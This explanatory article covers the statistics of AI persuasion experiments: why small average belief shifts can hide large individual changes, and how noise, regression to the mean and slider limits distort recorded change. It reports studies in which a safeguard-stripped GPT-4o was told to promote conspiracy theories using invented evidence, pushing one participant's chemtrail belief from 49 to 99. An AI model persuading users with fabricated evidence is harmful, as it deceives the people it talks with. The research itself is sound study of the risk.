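# Large individual belief shifts behind small average effects in AI persuasion studies

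## How one small average can come from very different individual changes

In AI persuasion studies, researchers instruct a chatbot built on a large language model to argue for a position, such as that a tax should rise or that a vaccine is safe, and measure how far the conversation changes what people believe or do. Published results usually give the average shift in belief across all participants. An average of 4 points on a 100-point scale could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that most people did not move at all while a few changed their minds almost completely. These cases are hard to tell apart because no experiment records how the same person would have answered both with and without the conversation.

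### The standard experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement on a slider from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and everyone rates the statement again at the end. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design with ten British policy proposals. Some participants debated a proposal with an AI or a human persuader, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes.

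Control participants, who have the neutral chat, also spend time typing to a chatbot and answer the same question twice, so any effect of those experiences on ratings should appear in both groups. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used chats about recycling, fluoride, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners for the same purpose, though its outcomes were mostly actions, such as signing a petition.

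Many studies try to raise some participants' belief ratings and lower others'. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the chatbot tried to raise belief in participants who started below 40 and lower it in those who started above 60. The direction was random for those in between. For everyone the chatbot had tried to move downward, the researchers replaced each rating with 100 minus that rating, so a positive change always means movement toward the chatbot's position. Otherwise, successful persuasion in the two directions would cancel out in the average.

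### Two outcomes for each person, one of them missing

Y(1) is the rating a person gives after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0) is the rating the same person would give at the same moment without it. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Someone who gives a rating of 62 after the conversation and would have given 55 without it has an individual effect of +7. Nobody can observe this effect, because each person gives only one of the two ratings, Y(1) after the conversation or Y(0) in the control group.

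The average treatment effect is the mean of these individual effects across everyone in the study. Researchers can estimate it despite the gap, because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between two means:

mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

Researchers use the treated group to estimate the first mean and the control group to estimate the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the persuasive effect as the gap in mean opinion between the two groups after the conversation. This calculation does not need the rating taken before the conversation. Researchers mostly use that rating to correct for chance differences between the groups, which makes the estimate more precise.

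Comparing a treated group with a control group can show the average effect, but little else. Suppose half the control group ends at 40 and half at 60, while half the treated group ends at 44 and half at 64. The average effect is 4 points. The treatment may have raised everyone's rating by 4. Or it may have moved the people who would have ended at 40 up to 64, a gain of 24, and the people who would have ended at 60 down to 44, a loss of 16. Both groups' ratings are the same in either case, so the comparison can't show which one happened.

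The pre–post change is an imperfect measure of the individual effect. It is a person's rating after the conversation minus their rating before it, so researchers can calculate it for every participant, plot the results and count the large changes. But it equals the individual effect only if the person would have given exactly the same rating again without the persuasion, and people also change their answers for other reasons.

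In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot about a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who got no disclosure about the chatbot, and by 6.3 points among people who learned its persuasive aim and its instructions. Both figures are pre–post changes, which are easy to confuse with the effect of the conversation. Every group had the persuasive conversation, and the group labeled "control" lacked only the disclosure. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of disclosure, which reduced the rise in support by about 6.8 points after statistical adjustment. The experiment can't show how much of the 12.6-point rise would have occurred after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as recycling.

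### Three populations with the same average

Take three imaginary populations, each with an average treatment effect of +4 points.

- Even: everyone moves 4 points.
- Concentrated: 10% of people move 40 points and the other 90% do not move (0.10 × 40 = 4).
- Mixed: 30% move up by 20 points, 20% move down by 10, and half do not move (0.30 × 20 − 0.20 × 10 = 4).

In the concentrated and mixed populations, not one person moves by 4 points.

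The effect on an election depends on how many people switch votes, which depends on where they started. Suppose everyone above 50 votes for the candidate the chatbot favours. The table gives the share of all voters who switch to that candidate in two simple electorates, one undecided and one sharply divided.

| Population | Everyone starts at 48 | Half start at 20, half at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 100% | 0% |
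| Concentrated | 10% | 10% |
| Mixed | 30% | 0% |

In the divided electorate, the concentrated population's movers must all start at 20, because nobody at 80 can rise 40 points. A small shift in everyone changes far more votes than large shifts in a few people when voters are near the line, but changes none when they are far from it. Real electorates are somewhere in between. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point and note that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races.

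Suppose the chatbot argues that a vaccine is safe. In the even population, a health service would gain nothing by choosing whom to talk to. In the concentrated population, nine in ten conversations achieve nothing, so a service that could recognise the receptive tenth would get the whole benefit from a tenth of the conversations. In the mixed population, a fifth of people come away trusting the vaccine less, and not talking to them would raise the average change from 4 points to 6.

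Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) give a starker medical example in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*. A drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points could save 250 of 1,000 patients and harm nobody, or it could save 350 and kill 100 who would have lived. Total deaths are the same either way, so a ministry that looks only at that total would rate the two cases equally. The difference would matter to a doctor deciding whom to treat and to the families of the 100.

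A single user's welfare depends even less on the average. Suppose the chatbot falsely argues that a prescribed medicine does more harm than good. Four points of extra doubt will rarely change what a user does. But in the concentrated population, one user in ten might go from 30 to 70 in their belief in the claim and stop taking the medicine. If harm begins only above some level of conviction, nearly all of it falls on that tenth. In the mixed population, the large shifts are smaller but more common, and the conversation does some good for the fifth of users who move away from the claim, because the claim is false.

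### From assumed individual effects to an average

Researchers planning an experiment have to guess the average effect to decide how many participants to recruit, and their guesses tend to be much too high. To address this, Gelman and his co-authors propose imagining the individual effects first and computing the average from them.

The planner begins with X, the effect on a person for whom the treatment works as intended. Under real conditions most effects will fall between 0 and X, so the planner spreads them in a bell curve centred on half of X, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) that is also half of X. This leaves room for a few people who respond by more than X and a few who respond in the wrong direction. Finally the planner sets aside a share of "pure nulls", people whom the treatment does not touch at all because they never took the pill or never paid attention. The result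 is

average effect ≈ (1 − share of pure nulls) × 0.5X

Gelman and colleagues suggest assuming by default that direct interventions in medicine and social science have no effect on 50% of people, and that marketing, which people mostly ignore, has no effect on 90%. The average effect is then a quarter of X in the first case and a twentieth of X in the second.

Suppose a chatbot moves an attentive and receptive person by 16 points. If half the participants don't move at all, the rule predicts an average of 4 points, with about 8% of all participants moving further than 16 points and about another 8% moving away from the chatbot's position. This population has the same average as the three above but is more realistic. The rule can also help readers spot results they may reasonably doubt. For example, if nine in ten people ignore a message and the reported average is still 4 points, the remaining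 tenth must have moved by 40 points on average.

Their example from political science concerns how knowing someone in an affected group (a gay person, someone who recently lost a job) changes views on a related policy. An earlier study by Gelman and Yotam Margalit had found effects mostly between 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, which they found surprisingly small. Suppose a third of people are firmly against the policy, a third are firmly for it, and a third are open to change. Of that open third, half do not change, 40% rise by one point and 10% fall by one. The average change across the population is then ⅓ × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.1. Since 13% of the population moves up a full point, 3% moves down a point and more than four in five do not move, the small average is about what one should have expected.

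A distribution of individual effects determines the average, but infinitely many distributions can produce the same average, and Gelman and colleagues admit that several of the numbers in the attitude example are arbitrary. The exercise helps rule out averages that would require absurd individual effects. It also shows that an average depends on the particular mix of people and circumstances. In another of their examples, a treatment saves 65% of a carefully screened group of patients but only 20% of a broader one, though it works the same way on each kind of patient. The same caution applies to AI persuasion studies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for instance, chose 60 policy issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, so their 12.6-point result should not be generalized to all political issues.

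### Slider points, standard deviations and changed sides

Current averages are mostly larger than 4 points when the conversation is openly about a policy. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found about 9 to 12 points for the leading models of spring 2025, and the 2026 experiments found 13.9 points for newer models. Opinions of famous politicians seem to move less. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points in an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election. These averages don't show how the changes were distributed, since 13.9 points could come from a shift of about 14 points in everyone, or of about 42 points in a third of the participants and none in the rest.

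Studies are also harder to compare because researchers report shifts in at least three units. The simplest is points on the slider. Another is the standard deviation. Researchers divide the average shift by the spread of ratings across people so that they can compare results from different scales. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, 6.8 points correspond to 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 27 points and a 4-point shift is about 0.15 standard deviations. Gelman and colleagues point out a drawback of this conversion, which is that the same shift in points looks larger in a sample of people with similar views than in a varied one, because the spread is smaller.

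The third unit is the share of people on each side of a yes/no question. Authors often use "percentage points" for both this share and movement on a slider, although the first counts people and the second measures distance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports the same experiment both ways. Relative to a control group, chatbots that argued against a higher US minimum wage moved participants by 0.519 on a five-point agreement scale and increased the share on the chatbot's side by 13.6 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants moved participants by 0.569 and increased the share by 20.3 percentage points. The movement on tuition was only about 10% larger than on wages, but the increase in the share was about 50% larger. Starting positions probably explain much of this.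 Before the conversations, participants gave the wage increase an average score of 4.15 and the tuition policy 2.83, so more of them had to move a long way on wages to change sides.

The same result can sound modest or alarming depending on the unit used to report it. In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes/no item. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point.

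The share of people who switch sides can overstate an AI's effect unless researchers subtract those who would have switched anyway. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. The 48% is not adjusted for the control group, where some opponents may also have ended up in support after a nonpolitical chat. The AI's own effect is the difference between those two shares.

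## What the recorded distributions of belief change look like

A few papers publish the distribution of pre–post belief changes as well as the average. In these papers, a minority of large changes can account for much of the average. The published distributions are not enough to tell whether the people who changed a lot are a separate kind of person.

### Reading an exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows the share of people whose belief moved at least a given number of points in the direction the chatbot argued for. The horizontal axis shows the number of points, and the vertical axis shows the share of people. The curve never rises from left to right, because anyone who moved at least 20 points also moved at least 10. A steep drop means many people moved by about that many points, and a long, low stretch on the right means a few people moved very far.

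The three imaginary populations from the previous section all have an average change of 4 points, but their curves look nothing alike:

| Moved at least | Even | Concentrated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 points | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 20 points | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 40 points | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The average change is the area under the curve (10% × 40 points in the concentrated population) minus the losses of people who moved the other way. Some people in the mixed population did, and the curve doesn't show them. If two groups have the same average, the one with more very large changes must also have either fewer small ones, in which case the two curves cross, or more movement in the wrong direction.

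Studies that don't plot the distribution of belief change often report only its average and standard deviation, which don't determine its shape. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports both figures for 835 people in five groups. One group had a model trained on conspiracy material, then on persuasive examples, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Attitudes in that group changed by an average of 0.185 on the study's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.247. A bell curve with those values would put about 23% of people below zero, but the same values would result if 36% of people moved by 0.515 and everyone else did not change. A standard test showed that the data departed from a bell curve, after allowing for group and starting attitude, but such a test does not identify the actual shape.

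In the same experiment, the average belief change was almost identical in a neutral control group (0.056) and a group that had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model (0.055). But individual changes varied more in the GPT-4 group, where the standard deviation was about a third larger (0.202 against 0.153). GPT-4 may have moved some people up and others down by similar amounts.

### Similar averages with different tails

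*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) includes exceedance curves for conversations about conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about. An AI classifier screened out descriptions that expressed firm belief or firm rejection, and the researchers kept only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The results therefore describe people with unsettled views and might be quite different for committed believers.

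In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory and told it that it could invent evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages, and then rated the theory again.

Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The curves were less alike. Moves of at least 10 or 20 points were more common when the AI promoted the theory, but moves of 40 points or more were over twice as common when it argued against the theory, at 16% against 7%. (These are the figures in the July 2026 revision. An earlier version has 13.7 points instead of 13.6, and 8% instead of 7%.)

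The 16% who dropped at least 40 points contributed at least 6.4 points (0.16 × 40) to the average of 12.1, more than half of it. The other 84% moved by less than 7 points on average. When the AI promoted the theory, the 7% with the largest moves may have contributed as little as 2.8 points to the average of 13.6, and the remaining 93% could have averaged as much as 11.6. Similar averages can therefore result from a fairly broad shift in one group and a much more concentrated one in the other.

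Costello and colleagues compared the two sets of changes with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the widest vertical gap between the two curves. It was 0.12 (0.11 in the earlier version), which means that the shares of people who had moved at least a given distance differed by at most 12 percentage points. If both groups, with about 546 people each, came from the same distribution, a gap above roughly 0.08 would appear one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.12 is unlikely to be due to chance. D measures the size of the widest gap but not its location. The gap at 40 points is 9 percentage points, so the widest gap is somewhere else, probably among the smaller moves that were more common when the AI promoted the theory.

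The researchers compared the full distributions post hoc, meaning they had not planned the comparison before collecting the data. This is less of a problem for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which covers shifts of every size, than for the 40-point cutoff, since a cutoff of 30 or 50 might have given a less striking contrast. The revised paper reports that the pattern replicated in Study 4, which is better evidence than the original finding because by then the researchers knew what to look for. However, the earlier version describes the two directions as comparable in impact in Study 2, where 814 people talked with ordinary GPT-4o.

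The slider may also explain part of the asymmetry. Only someone who starts at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only someone who starts at 40 or above can fall by 40. People who heard arguments against their theory started at 55 on average. If the other group started at about the same level, as random assignment should ensure, more people had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes of belief, but they want further research before concluding this. A fairer comparison would use only people who started between 40 and 60, who had room to move 40 points either way.

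Differences between topics also add to the spread. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by an average of 26 points among people who had chosen 9/11, 17.5 points for COVID-19 theories and 14.3 points for the Kennedy assassination. Belief in theories about rigged US elections fell by only 5.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of these groups were small (43 people chose 9/11 across both directions), so the exact figures are uncertain. Because participants chose their own theories, the data can't show whether a person whose belief fell by 45 points was easy to persuade or had picked a theory that is easy to argue against.

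One participant's belief in the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the AI argued for it. Their messages went from mild concern to a call for everyone to stand up to those in power. The researchers then explained that the AI had given misleading information, and the participant's rating fell to 10 after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

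On an exceedance curve drawn before the correction, this person counts as a mover at every threshold up to 50 points. The curve can't show whether the change would have lasted, and one more conversation lowered this person's rating by 89 points. The average participant showed the same pattern, but with smaller changes. In Study 1, the correction lowered average belief by 17.7 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level.

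An average can also combine two kinds of conversation with opposite effects. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to promote a theory using only accurate arguments, and belief rose by an average of just 4.8 points. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not really promote the theory. It often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which implies a rise of about 8 points in the others. On a graph of the changes, the people whose belief fell would look like people who resisted persuasion, though many of them had moved in the direction of the arguments they heard.

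### Two groups, or one distribution cut in half

The studies so far measured belief before and after the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also measured it after every message from the AI. In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" with OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI argued against the claim if a participant's first rating was above 50 and for it otherwise.

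The researchers then sorted the 84 belief paths into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The 40 people in the other moved by about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. This looks like a version of the concentrated population in which nearly half the people move.

The sorting method, however, would have produced two clusters in any case. In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses the number of groups in advance, here two. The computer places two centres among the data, assigns each person to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. The procedure does not check whether a single group would describe the data just as well.

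K-means splits a single bell curve in two at the middle, and the average of each half lies about 0.8 standard deviations from the cut. If the 84 changes came from one bell curve with an average of 24 points and a standard deviation of 25, k-means would return two groups of about 42 people, with average changes of 4 and 44 points. These are almost exactly the published figures. The comparison is rough because Moore and colleagues clustered whole belief paths, not just final changes. But they acknowledge that their clusters largely reflect overall movement, so one continuous range of responses could account for most of the result.

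The spread inside the low-movement cluster would be more informative than its average. A real group of non-movers would all have changes close to zero, while the low-movement half of that imaginary bell curve would have a standard deviation of about 15 points and include people who had moved well away from the AI's position.

Starting positions could also help explain the two clusters. Of the 84 people, 54 began at 65 or higher, so the AI argued for lower ratings and they had a lot of room to move down. People were more likely to end up in the high-movement cluster if they started with higher ratings or if the AI made more emotional appeals in their conversations. The clusters may therefore partly reflect where people started and what they read, rather than how persuadable they are. Asking for a rating after every message could also have affected the paths. Moore and colleagues note that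 repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable.

A dip test, which looks for more than one peak, would help to decide whether the clusters are real. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest single-peaked distribution, and compares that distance with what chance would produce in a single-peaked sample of the same size. A clear positive result would be evidence against one smooth range of responses. A negative result would mean much less, especially with 84 people, because real groups can overlap so much that their peaks merge. Two equally large bell curves of the same width form a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

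The other check is to fit a single bell curve to the changes, then a mixture of two, and see whether the mixture fits enough better to justify its extra parameters (a second centre, a second width and the share of people in each group). The analyst can use a score that penalises extra parameters, such as the Bayesian information criterion, or test both models on people whose data were held back from the fitting. A lopsided distribution can mislead this comparison, because two bell curves usually fit it better than one even when it has only one peak. Changes on a slider with fixed ends are often lopsided, so the analyst should also fit a single skewed curve.

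Moore and colleagues report neither check, and they call their behavioral findings provisional. Even clear passes on both checks would show only that the belief changes fall into two groups. Showing that there are two types of people would also require finding the same individuals in the same group on other topics.

### Unchanged, strengthened and reversed answers

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly the people whose beliefs do not change at all. Its 304 participants each judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions. They rated each statement, read a single AI response to it, and rated it again. The AI always gave the correct answer on the factual claims, and it was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's view on the opinions.

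In 22.1% of cases, the rating changed by less than a point. In 28.7%, participants became surer of a view the AI shared, in 21.0% they switched to the AI's side, and in 9.0% they kept an opposing view but held it less strongly. In the remaining 19.3%, they moved against the AI's position.

These are shares of roughly 7,300 responses, not of people. The 22.1% could mean that about a fifth of participants never changed an answer, or that every participant gave the same answer twice on about five of their 24 statements. The screen layout probably raised the figure, because a mark on the slider showed participants their earlier answer and let them repeat it exactly without remembering it.

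Most changes were between 0 and about 25 points toward the AI's position, but the distributions mostly had a smaller second peak near 50. A dip test might detect this kind of feature, but it does not require two kinds of people, since the same person could easily make a large shift on one statement and a small one on another. The slider did not allow an answer of exactly 50, so everyone had to take a side. Someone who goes from fairly sure that a claim is false (25) to fairly sure that it is true (75) moves 50 points, while someone who starts at 80 and already agrees with the AI can move at most 20 points further toward its position. Wu and colleagues estimate that shifts toward the AI were about 25 points smaller when participants thought it agreed with them, after accounting for other factors such as the strength of their initial belief.

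Nearly two in five of the apparent moves against the AI came from cases where participants misidentified which side it had taken. This happened in about 10% of cases, and 75% of those ended in a move against the AI's actual position, compared with 13% of the rest. When the researchers reclassified the answers by what participants thought the AI had argued, the share that moved against it fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Anyone who sees a group move the wrong way in a persuasion study should probably check for such misunderstandings before concluding that the message backfired.

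Some people's slider ratings moved by 40 points, so the data rule out a uniform shift of 12 points. They also give little support to a clean division into movers and non-movers, because starting positions, topics and the slider itself can all produce similar patterns. The data show changes from before to after the conversation, which are not the same as effects of the AI, and Costello and colleagues had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation.

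## Why a large recorded change may not be an effect of the AI

A participant's rating can move 25 points during a study without the AI having persuaded them of anything, because a pre–post change is the sum of three parts:

recorded change = individual effect + change that would have happened anyway + rating error

Part of a recorded change can be a real shift in belief that would have occurred without the persuasive conversation. A person might begin to doubt a theory while writing out their reasons for believing it. Another part is rating error, which occurs because people convert a belief into a number slightly differently each time. This error affects both the first and second ratings.

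In a control group the individual effect is zero, so the recorded changes there consist only of the other two parts. Subtracting the control group's figure estimates the AI's average effect, but not how many people the AI moved a long way.

### Counting the large movers

Suppose that without any persuasion, the difference between a person's two ratings follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Then 4.8% of untreated people rise by 20 points or more. If a chatbot adds exactly 4 points to everyone's second rating, anyone who would have risen by 16 points now rises by 20, and the share rising by at least 20 points grows to 9.1%. A researcher who subtracts the control group's share would conclude that the chatbot moved 4.3% of people by 20 points or more, when it moved everyone by only 4.

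The table shows the three imaginary populations from earlier, each with an average effect of 4 points, after the same noise is added. The calculation ignores the limits at the ends of the slider.

| Population | Chatbot moved them up 20 points or more | Recorded a rise of 20 points or more | Excess over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0% | 4.8% | – |
| Even | 0% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
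| Concentrated | 10% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | 30% | 17.5% | 12.7% |

The excess is too high for the even population, roughly right for the concentrated one and far too low for the mixed one. In the mixed population the chatbot moved 30% of people by 20 points, but half of them recorded a smaller rise because noise pulled their ratings down. A researcher also cannot tell from the excess how many people the chatbot moved or by how much. For example, an excess of 4.3% would also appear if the chatbot moved about 5% of people by 40 points and had no effect on anyone else.

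Noise matters much less at higher cutoffs. With the same standard deviation of 12, fewer than one untreated person in 2,000 would rise by 40 points or more.

### Where false movement comes from

Few people have an exact number in mind when they use a slider. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at ratings from visitors to debunkbot.com, a public website where an AI argues against a conspiracy theory the visitor chooses. Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. When someone uses the scale this coarsely, their rating may jump 50 points even though their belief has shifted only a little. The site's slider also starts at 50, so anyone who clicks past a question is recorded as 50% certain. A believer who sets the slider to 90 the first time and clicks past it the second time would appear to have dropped 40 points.

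Researchers usually measure this problem with reliability, r, the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing relevant happens in between. An r of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

Unreliable ratings also cause regression to the mean when researchers choose people by their first answer. Some people who rate a theory at 90 really believe it that strongly, while others usually sit nearer 80 and happened to answer high. The latter tend to come back down, so the average falls even if nobody's belief changes. For ratings with a stable mean and spread, the expected second rating is

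group mean + r × (first rating − group mean)

If the group mean is 40 and the correlation between two ratings is 0.9, people who first answer 90 average 85 the next time. If the correlation is 0.7, they average 75, and this 15-point fall looks the same as successful debunking. Researchers can largely avoid this error by selecting people on one rating and measuring change from a separate, later one.

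*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) included a control group that rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after a chat about an unrelated topic. Their average belief across all the theories rose by 1.64 points, but it fell by 3.32 points on the theories that each person had initially rated above the midpoint. The two results come from the same people and conversations, and differ only in which theories are counted. Among treated participants, whose AI conversation was about a different conspiracy theory, belief in the theories they had initially rated above the midpoint fell by 9.39 points, and about a third of that drop would probably have happened anyway.

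Regression to the mean can also make strong believers look especially easy to persuade. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found the largest decreases among the Republicans who had been surest that the 2020 election was fraudulent. The highest initial ratings tend to regress the most, so these decreases are best compared with those of equally strong believers in the control group.

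In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between treated and control participants depended on their initial belief. They ran experiments within days of the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. They detected no such dependence in the Trump experiment. In the Kirk experiment, the effect grew by about 1.5 points for every 10 points of initial belief, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 3 points. If strong believers are easier to persuade, the difference is probably modest.

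The ends of the slider also distort changes. When someone answers 100, rating error can only lower their next answer, and the slider can't record an increase if the AI makes them even surer. On the DebunkBot site, 9% of visitors answered 100 both times, the most common pair of answers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also ran a small supplementary study without a control group. Its 101 participants started at 88 on average and fell by 11 points. The 57 who started at 90 or above fell by about 12. Some of that drop could come from the ceiling and from regression to the mean, particularly because the survey company they used is known for inattentive respondents.

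Participants may also answer to please the researcher, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group doesn't remove this bias, because control participants who chatted about firefighters heard no argument to agree with. Any politeness in the treated group is therefore counted as an effect of the AI. The way a study is presented can also make participants less willing to report a change. The DebunkBot site invites visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, and Dollman suspects that this slightly antagonistic framing encourages trolling and stubbornness.

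Two results from the 2024 study count against politeness as the main explanation. The average fall in belief lasted for two months, when participants had little reason to keep answering politely. And when participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, the AI's arguments did not detectably lower belief, although politeness should have lowered reported belief there too. This second result is weak evidence because real conspiracies made up only 1.2% of cases, and the effect could be anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

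### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether one patient has improved. They often use the reliable change index:

index = change ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of first ratings across people, and r is the reliability. SD × √(1 − r) is the typical error in a single rating. The formula includes a 2 because a change contains the errors of two ratings. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, rating error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time.

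With an SD of 25 points and an r of 0.9, the denominator is 11.2 points and the threshold is about 22 points. The earlier example assumed 12 points of noise, which is close to this denominator, so it describes a fairly reliable slider.

A 30-point change would therefore be good evidence that this person's answer reflects more than rating error. It would not show that the AI caused the change, since someone who would have changed their mind anyway is just as likely to pass the test. The index is also poor for counting how many people changed their beliefs. Among 1,000 people whose beliefs never moved, about 50 would pass, 25 in each direction. The index also misses many real effects. If the AI raised someone's belief by 15 points, the recorded rise would exceed the threshold only about 27% of the time.

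The threshold depends heavily on r, which AI persuasion studies would have to measure by asking untreated people twice. At an r of 0.8, the threshold rises from 22 points to 31. Analysts also have to take SD and r from the same kind of sample. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, everyone started between 25 and 75, and the SD of first ratings was only about 11 points. Combining that SD with an r of 0.9 from the general public would give a threshold of about 10 points, which is far too low, because excluding firm believers and firm skeptics doesn't make the remaining people's ratings more accurate. If each rating contained as much error as before, r in this group would be about 0.5 and the threshold would still be 22 points.

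### "Responders" and "backlash"

Of the DebunkBot visitors in Dollman's analysis, 61% became less certain of their theory, 17% became more certain and 23% did not change. Everyone had the conversation, so the data don't show how any of them would have answered without it, or whether the AI caused the changes in either direction.

A visitor whose certainty rose by 5 points might have become surer because of the AI, or might have given a higher number the second time anyway. Their certainty might even have risen by 10 points without the conversation, in which case the AI reduced it by 5 points, although the recorded change looks like backlash. In the even population, where the chatbot moves nobody the wrong way, noise would still make 37% of people record a move that way.

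Medical researchers make the same mistake when they call every patient who improves on a drug a "responder". Some of those patients would have improved anyway, and some other patients who got worse on the drug would have got even worse without it.

The DebunkBot figures are still some evidence of an effect. If symmetrical rating error were the only cause of the changes, roughly 39% of people would have moved in each direction. The actual split is very lopsided. Regression to the mean could explain part of the imbalance, because most visitors presumably named a theory they rated highly, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

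A control group would help a great deal. If 17% of treated people and 30% of controls became more certain, the AI must have prevented some increases in certainty. The difference of 13 percentage points would still be a net figure, because the AI could have made a few people more certain while preventing a larger number of increases.

### The 2024 DebunkBot experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand established the design that later conspiracy experiments follow. Their participants, all Americans, described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of the rest to three rounds of conversation in which the AI argued against the theory. The other 40%, the control group, talked with it about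 the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. Belief fell by 21% from its starting level among treated participants and by 1% among controls. In Study 2, the effect was 12.3 points, with falls of 19% and 3%. The conversation therefore caused nearly all of the average drop in the treated groups.

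It makes sense that the controls moved so little. In Study 1, the cutoff at 50 removed only 56 people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and kept 774, so selection on the first rating was weak and should have caused little regression to the mean. The cutoff removed a larger share in Study 2 (209 people, with 1,553 kept), and the controls there fell slightly more. Writing about the theory before rating it might also have shifted the first rating. To check, the researchers looked at 303 people whose theory matched one they had rated before writing anything, and the effect in that group was still 12 points.

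After the conversation in Study 1, 27.4% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. Since believers in the control group rarely fell below the midpoint during the half-hour survey, the difference of 25 percentage points is good evidence that the AI moved a substantial number of people from belief to disbelief.

The share of participants who crossed the midpoint is weak evidence of large individual effects, because crossing also depends on where a person starts. Participants started at about 84 on average, so a typical one would have had to fall 34 points to reach the midpoint. But if the AI lowered everyone's belief by 17 points, anyone who would otherwise have ended up between 50 and 67 would cross. That group could include about a quarter of participants. If they would otherwise have averaged 58, everyone else would have had to average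 about 92 to match the overall average, which is plausible for people describing a favorite conspiracy theory. The share who crossed is therefore compatible with a uniform effect as well as with a few dramatic conversions.

These percentages come from the original version of the paper, which has since needed corrections. In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reported that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected data release of September 2026 reduces the samples to 748 and 1,346 people and keeps the headline reduction of about 20%. The exact crossing shares may shift a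 little, but the gap between 27% and 2% is unlikely to disappear.

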